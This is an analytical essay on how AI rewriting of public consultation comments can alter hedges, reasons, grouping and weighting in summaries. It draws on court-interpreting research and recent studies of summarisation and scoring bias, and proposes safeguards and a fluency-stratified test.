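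Angermeyer objects to copying a witness's style because listeners judge hesitant or non-standard speech harshly out of prejudice, and sounding less credible doesn't make a witness less truthful. An interpreter who imitates a witness's non-standard grammar would be acting out a stereotype for people inclined to believe it. Some of the "errors" that Hale wanted interpreters to reproduce were ordinary features of non-standard Spanish.

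Angermeyer is persuasive about grammar and accent, but less so about hedges. "We was home" and "we were home" make the same claim, while "I think we were home" makes a weaker one. This supports correcting spelling and grammar in public comments but leaving hedges such as "maybe" in place.

Interpreters find the rules hard to follow. *Translatability of speech style in court interpreting* reports that reproducing hesitations, repetitions and incoherence is very demanding, and that time pressure and differences between languages limit how fully interpreters can do it. *Specialised Experts in Court*, which covers Australia, describes accuracy of manner as "chronically overlooked in both theory and practice". Changing the manner of a comment is harder to justify in AI rewriting, because the AI works within one language and can copy a word like "maybe".

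### What an interpreter can do that a rewriter can't

The model code allows interpreters to interrupt and ask a speaker to repeat or rephrase something they don't understand. When they do, they must make clear that they are speaking for themselves. They must also correct any mistake they discover.

In an Australian case that Hale cites, a lawyer put it to an Aboriginal witness that an old man "didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness said yes. In some languages this confirms the negative statement, but an English-speaking court could easily take it to mean that the man did go. The interpreter explained aloud that the witness was agreeing that the man didn't go. This resolved the ambiguity, but everyone heard both the original answer and the interpretation, and the lawyer could have asked again. A rewriter would write only "The old man did not go in the boat," and readers would not see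 the original answer.

People in the room can also object. When one of Berk-Seligson's interpreters told a defence lawyer that she had already translated a question, the lawyer, who was repeating it on purpose, replied, "Try again." In another case, a father told his daughter, who was interpreting for him, to call the other man an idiot. She said, "My father won't accept your offer." Her father knew enough English to notice the change and scolded her for it. Someone who wrote to a ministry months ago isn't there to object when their comment is rewritten.

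Some of Hale's interpreters made witnesses sound better and others worse, so their errors would partly cancel out over many trials, though not for any one witness. An organiser, by contrast, usually applies a single model to every comment. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments are tentative and the model makes half of them firmer, 500 people will sound surer than they were, with few errors in the other direction to offset them. Most of the models Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

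A court record may contain only the interpreter's version of what a witness said, but a written consultation starts with the participant's own text. Organisers can keep that text, show it beside the rewrite and count how many hedges the AI removed. Hale and Berk-Seligson needed many hours of transcription to do such a count.

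## What rewritten comments do to summaries and weights

Ministers and councillors rarely read every comment in a consultation. They read a summary, a ranking or a list of arguments, and AI rewriting may have affected which comments appear there. How much an added "because" matters depends on how the comments are then summarised, ranked or turned into a list of arguments.

### Three comments and a weighting rule

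A council asks whether it should close a street to cars, and three residents reply. Resident A wants a pedestrian crossing instead and gives two clear reasons. Resident B writes only "Close it." Resident C writes, "Please no close. Ambulance come for my father, other way long long." C gives one reason, though a hurried reader might miss it.

The council wants reasoned comments to count for more, so it gives each comment a weight of 1 plus its number of reasons. If *r* is the number of reasons, a comment's share of the total influence is

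*s*ᵢ = (1 + *r*ᵢ) / Σ(1 + *r*ⱼ).

A rewriter then adds to B's comment that closing the street would make the air cleaner. It can't interpret C's sentence about the ambulance, so it writes, "The street should stay open."

| Resident | Reasons in the original | Share | Reasons after rewriting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 16.7% | 1 | 33.3% |
| C | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 16.7% |

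C's comment originally had twice the weight of B's and now has half, though neither resident has changed their mind. The total is still three reasons, so a council has to compare the comments one by one to notice the change. The fraction of all influence that has moved from one person to another is half the sum of the absolute changes in share, ½ Σ|*s*′ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|, which here is 16.7%.

Adding reasons evenly would also change the shares. If the rewriter gave all three residents one extra reason, the weights would rise from 3, 1 and 2 to 4, 2 and 3. The shares would become 44.4%, 22.2% and 33.3%, so A would lose influence to B. A council might prefer that result, but it could achieve it openly by reducing the bonus for reasons.

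Most organisers don't use an explicit formula like this one, and nobody can look up the weights behind a language model's choice of "main arguments".

### Counting, grouping and removing duplicates

Reasons added in rewriting affect the result most directly when someone counts arguments, and they may also favour particular interests. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal rules, asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared their answers with what real commenters had said. The models mostly made claims that government and industry commenters had made. They rarely made those of labour unions, advocates or individuals, even when the prompt gave them a persona. These models were writing new comments, but a rewriter that has to guess why a nurse opposes a rule may draw on the same arguments, in which case the count would credit the nurse with an industry's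 reasons.

A rewriter's wording could end up in a regulation. In the *DOCKET* data, when agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording 11–26% of the time.

Resolving an ambiguity can move a comment into a different group. If a rewriter turns "No more house for student" into an objection, the software will group it with the objections. The choice of model affects the groups even without rewriting. In *When Models Disagree*, four models read 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in the federal food-assistance programme. On a sample of 150 comments, each model agreed with human labels of support or opposition more than 92% of the time on average. But the models' average theme counts ranged from 137 to 237.

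The researchers compared the models' theme labels using Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two lists share divided by the number of distinct labels across both lists. It averaged 0.13 when the same model used different prompts and 0.03 between different models. Some of the disagreement is only in wording, because the measure treats "food access" and "access to food" as unrelated. Still, an organiser who tested these models only on stance would not see how differently they sorted the comments.

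If one rewriter processes every comment first, the four models will probably agree more, because they will all work from the same interpretation. An organiser could mistake this agreement for accuracy. A fixed list of 17 categories had a similar effect in the study, removing the deepest disagreements between the models. The researchers concluded that the list had suppressed these disagreements without resolving them.

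Shared phrasing can also make different comments look alike. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite AI research papers, which made the papers 6.5% more similar to one another, as measured by embeddings. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), however, when a model polished two reviews of the same paper, the overlap between the reviews' claims rose by only 0.5 percentage points.

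These results are compatible, because the papers may have become similar in wording while still making different claims. But clustering software works from embeddings, so similar wording can be enough to put two comments in the same cluster. This may explain some of the tidier clusters that Lequeu and colleagues got after rewriting.

Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, explain that organisers of very large online dialogues may have to remove near-identical statements to save participants' time and avoid spreading votes too thinly. If two residents want a van for different reasons and a rewriter turns their comments into the same sentence, one resident's comment could be removed from the vote.

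*Twice-Told Critiques* also reports that the checking model could match 94.7% of the reviewers' original claims to the polished text, compared with 86.2% when the rewriter worked only from an outline of their points. This gives some reassurance about omissions, but it doesn't measure how many claims the model added. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a case in which a model added new information to a review when asked only to polish it, though the prompt did not tell it to preserve the content.

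### Whose comments a summary leaves out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well model-written summaries represent individual people. For the DeliberationBank dataset, the researchers collected 3,000 opinions, from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise samples of them. In 4,500 further responses, people wrote their own opinion, then judged how well a summary represented it and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking the summary was. The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score 18 summarisers. Overall scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1.

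The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked contributors whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the summarisers represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, regardless of what their writers thought of them. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

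People who considered themselves a minority often said nothing unusual, and the two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%. One person, for example, wrote that they weren't sure whether the tariffs would help or hurt. The researchers think summarisers overlook such comments because people express them with less confidence or clarity. If so, a rewriter could help these people by making their comments clearer, but if it deletes "I'm not sure" to do so, the summary will include a view they don't hold.

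The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it consists of examples and includes no measure of clarity. The scoring model could also be a cause. Its scores correlated with human judgements at about 0.48, much better than the next-best model's 0.20 but far from perfect, so it may be worse at recognising a hesitant opinion even when the summary includes it.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To track individual speakers, they had another model list everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, then used software to compare this with the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary scored about 0.

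Cunningham and colleagues tried summarising each debate in one step and in stages. In the most elaborate version, a model broke each speech down into its issue, position, arguments and proposals. It then summarised each of these across all the speeches and combined the results. The estimates below are calculated from the regression coefficients they report.

| Summariser | One step: first speaker | One step: middle | One step: last | In stages: first speaker | In stages: middle | In stages: last |
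|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 summarized a debate in one step, it represented the first speaker better (a score of 0.46) than a speaker in the middle (0.17). Summarizing in stages narrowed this gap from 0.28 (before rounding) to 0.12, partly because it represented the first speaker less well. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias.

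Restating each contribution before summarising helped people whom a one-step summary would have neglected, which is a good argument for doing it. But the speeches came from politicians, who usually give arguments for their positions. A template with a space for arguments could lead a model to invent one for a resident who wrote only "Close it."

Working in stages did not remove the other differences. The models represented speakers of other languages less well than English speakers, especially when there was less text online in their language. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have occurred in translation. The scoring software may also be less reliable for these languages. The models also covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more fully than other speeches, and this was clearest in the Claude models.

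### Higher scores for confident writing

An organiser might also ask a model to score comments and put the best arguments first. The most detailed recent test of what raises such scores used scientific papers. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference in four styles, without changing the research. Two of the styles differed in how confident they sounded, and the other two in features typical of native and non-native English. Six models then reviewed every version.

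All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hesitant one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8% only in their hesitant form.

Native-sounding versions had little or no advantage. They won 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native versions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These results provide little evidence about broken English, because the researchers deliberately kept the non-native versions grammatical.

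Hedges seem to have affected the scores most. When the researchers added hedges to the confident papers, scores fell for all three models, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect. The hesitant papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so they were unusually cautious for scientific writing. Short public comments can easily have a higher rate of hedges, since "Maybe a van?" has one in three words.

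If a rewriter tends to make text sound more certain, as most of Belem and colleagues' models did, scoring models like these could rank a tentative participant higher because the rewrite dropped a "maybe". Mock jurors also rated a witness higher when the interpreter left out the witness's hedges. A scorer can reasonably give less credit to a weaker claim, but the evidence in each pair of papers was the same.

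The best evidence on writing with real errors comes from *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026). The study used emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. Six models and 1,536 Japanese people rated the writers on five-point scales without being told anything about them. These are the gaps in ratings between the learners' emails and the native versions.

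| Quality rated | Japanese raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and clarity | −1.11 | −0.95 |
| Intelligence, competence and education | −0.57 | −0.62 |

The first gap is unsurprising because the learners did write less fluently, but the second is a judgement about the writers that their grammar does not justify. All six models rated the learners lower on both scales, and on warmth and trustworthiness. A rewriter could remove much of this penalty by correcting the language, without adding any reasons.

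Scoring models may also give higher scores to longer text and text in a model-like style. In Baumann and colleagues' study, rewriting raised papers' scores from AI reviewers by an average of 0.45 points. The rewriter had an AI review of each paper to work from, so it could address specific criticisms as well as polish the prose. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also reports inflated scores for papers in a model-written style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite Kousha and Thelwall's finding that, in many fields, text length was more closely associated with ChatGPT's evaluations than with experts'. A model that scores longer text higher could raise a comment's score for padding like that in the Grand Débat rewrites.

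Fluency does not explain every preference models show. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that models choosing between two answers favoured some languages over others, even after accounting for how predictable the text was to a model. Human readers do not always reward better writing either, as the petitions on Change.org showed.

### What happens without rewriting

Leaving comments as they are is not neutral either. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested how well models respond to non-native English. The researchers took real chatbot requests written in Chinese, such as requests to edit a text or draft a message, and had a model translate each into English at several levels of proficiency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models and had another model rate the responses.

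They graded the requests from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each extra point on a quality was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. If the relationship is linear, a request graded 1 on a quality would get a response 0.12 to 0.42 points worse than a request graded 4. For comparison, making a model ten times larger improved responses by about 0.21 points.

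The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their responses, but they did copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary. A summariser that did the same might correct a resident's spelling but still describe their idea less well than a fluent neighbour's.

The study tested writing requests, not consultation comments, and a model simulated the non-native English. Low grades for content also reflected vague or undeveloped ideas, which any reader would find harder to answer. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse responses. These results support correcting mistakes before analysis, but they don't show that a comment needs extra reasons.

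Rewriting may give more prominence to people who write badly, whom a model might otherwise overlook or underrate, but the model may then get their views wrong. To decide whether to rewrite comments, organisers need to measure both effects by running the same texts through the system with and without rewriting.

### The same complaints decided twice

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two GPT models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies. They rewrote each complaint in 36 versions, imitating writers of different ages, areas, education levels and socioeconomic status. Each GPT model then decided, for its own versions, whether the company should do nothing (0), take action without paying (1) or pay money (2). A third model, Jev, gave each outcome a probability for every version in both sets.

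For 500 of these complaints, GPT-4o-mini also rewrote each of its own versions in one plain, polite style before the decision. The rewriting should have reduced any unequal treatment caused by the original differences in style. The table compares the results for GPT-4o-mini and Jev. Positive numbers mean a better outcome for the first group.

| Deciding model | Groups compared | Before standardising | After standardising |
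|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | College and high-school education | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High and low socioeconomic status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev | College and high-school education | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Jev | Older and younger | +0.015 | −0.012 |

Standardising nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's gaps, the strongest evidence so far that rewriting can make treatment fairer. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, which became almost as large in the other direction. An organiser therefore can't assume that a rewriter that works fairly with one model will work fairly with another.

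The benefit was also small. Before rewriting, GPT-4o-mini awarded money to complaints in a college-educated style 0.63 percentage points more often than to those in a high-school style. Rewriting reduced the gap to 0.14 points. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reduction.

Rewriting did not make individual decisions reliably more consistent. Small differences in wording between two versions of the same complaint could still change the outcome. In a separate analysis, Jev's probability of awarding money depended far more on which of the two GPT models wrote the version than on whether the complaint sounded educated. The choice of model accounted for 47% of the variation within complaints, while effects of the imitated writer's background that appeared with both models accounted for only about 1.6%.

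Priest also had two other models compare samples of the texts with their originals. In 6.5% of the standardised texts, at least one model reported a factual change that could affect the outcome. Both reported one in only 0.2%, so the true rate is uncertain.

Of the available tests, this one comes closest to following rewriting from the original text to the final decision. Its main weakness is that its writers were simulated. A GPT model put every complaint into coherent English before the standardising began, so the study could not test what happens to a fragment that nobody fully understands. It also measured decisions about single complaints, whereas reviewers in a consultation divide limited attention among many comments.

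### Keeping the originals in use

Organisers can get some of the benefits of rewriting without letting the rewrites determine the result, for example by using them only for sorting. The software groups the rewritten comments, and the summariser then receives the originals from each group. Lequeu and colleagues' control test favoured groups built from rewrites, which supports this approach. A misread comment could still end up in the wrong group, but the summariser would have the original wording. The summariser might still add reasons that commenters didn't give or neglect the less fluent comments.

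Another approach is to tag whatever the rewriter adds and leave it out of the count. In the example of the three residents, removing B's added reason would give weights of 3, 1 and 1, or shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. B would no longer benefit from the invented reason, but C's share would still be well below the original 33.3%, because tagging additions doesn't restore a reason the rewriter dropped. Organisers would need to tag omissions too.

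A summary can also link each claim to the comments that support it, as Bertaglia and colleagues' system does with quotations. *Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025) reports users' reactions to a tool that answers questions about EU consultations and lists its sources beside each answer. Some users objected to the selection of sources, which they could do because the sources were visible. One didn't see why an answer drew on Slovakia, and another wanted examples from more countries. But the tool translated only its answers, so readers might not be able to check sources in languages they don't know.

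A summary's links need to lead to the original comments, because a rewritten comment will appear to support any reason the rewriter added. Links show only the comments that the summary used. To find the comments it missed, organisers could adapt Cunningham and colleagues' method, giving each comment a number in the summary and checking how much of it remains.

The most thorough option is to run the whole analysis on both the originals and the rewrites. Organisers can then calculate how much influence moved between participants and have someone read the comments whose group or weight changed.

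| Design | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by rewrites, summarise originals | Keeps added reasons out of the summariser's input | Comments sorted into the wrong group |
| Tag additions | Stops added reasons from counting | Reasons that the rewriter dropped |
| Link claims to originals | Exposes claims that no participant made | Comments that the summary ignores |
| Analyse both versions | Shows whose influence changed | Errors that affect both versions equally |

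Comparing the analyses of the original and rewritten comments does not show which is right. A person has to check, because the rewrite may have made clear an idea that the analysis of the originals missed. *When Models Disagree* recommends a similar check for comments that models interpret differently, and suggests keeping each interpretation with a quotation from the comment. A human annotator who checked 40 comments this way, after seeing the models' labels, often found an interpretation that none of the models had produced. The person checking should therefore be free to reject both analyses.

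### A test by contributors' fluency

Organisers still need to test the whole process with fluent and non-fluent participants. Each participant would write a comment, then explain in an interview what they meant before seeing any rewrite. The interview would be in their first language, with any support they needed.

The researchers would then prepare three versions of every comment: the original, one with only clear errors corrected, and one fully rewritten. They would group, summarise and weight each version in the same way, and repeat the test with several rewriters because Priest found that the choice of rewriter can matter so much. Interviewers who didn't know which version had produced a result would compare it with what each person had said.

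Tests of AI rewriting should measure separately, for each level of fluency, how much of what people meant reached the summary and how many views the summary attributed to them that they didn't hold. A single accuracy score could hide the error when a rewriter gets more of commenter C's comment into the summary but adds a reason about clean air that C never gave.
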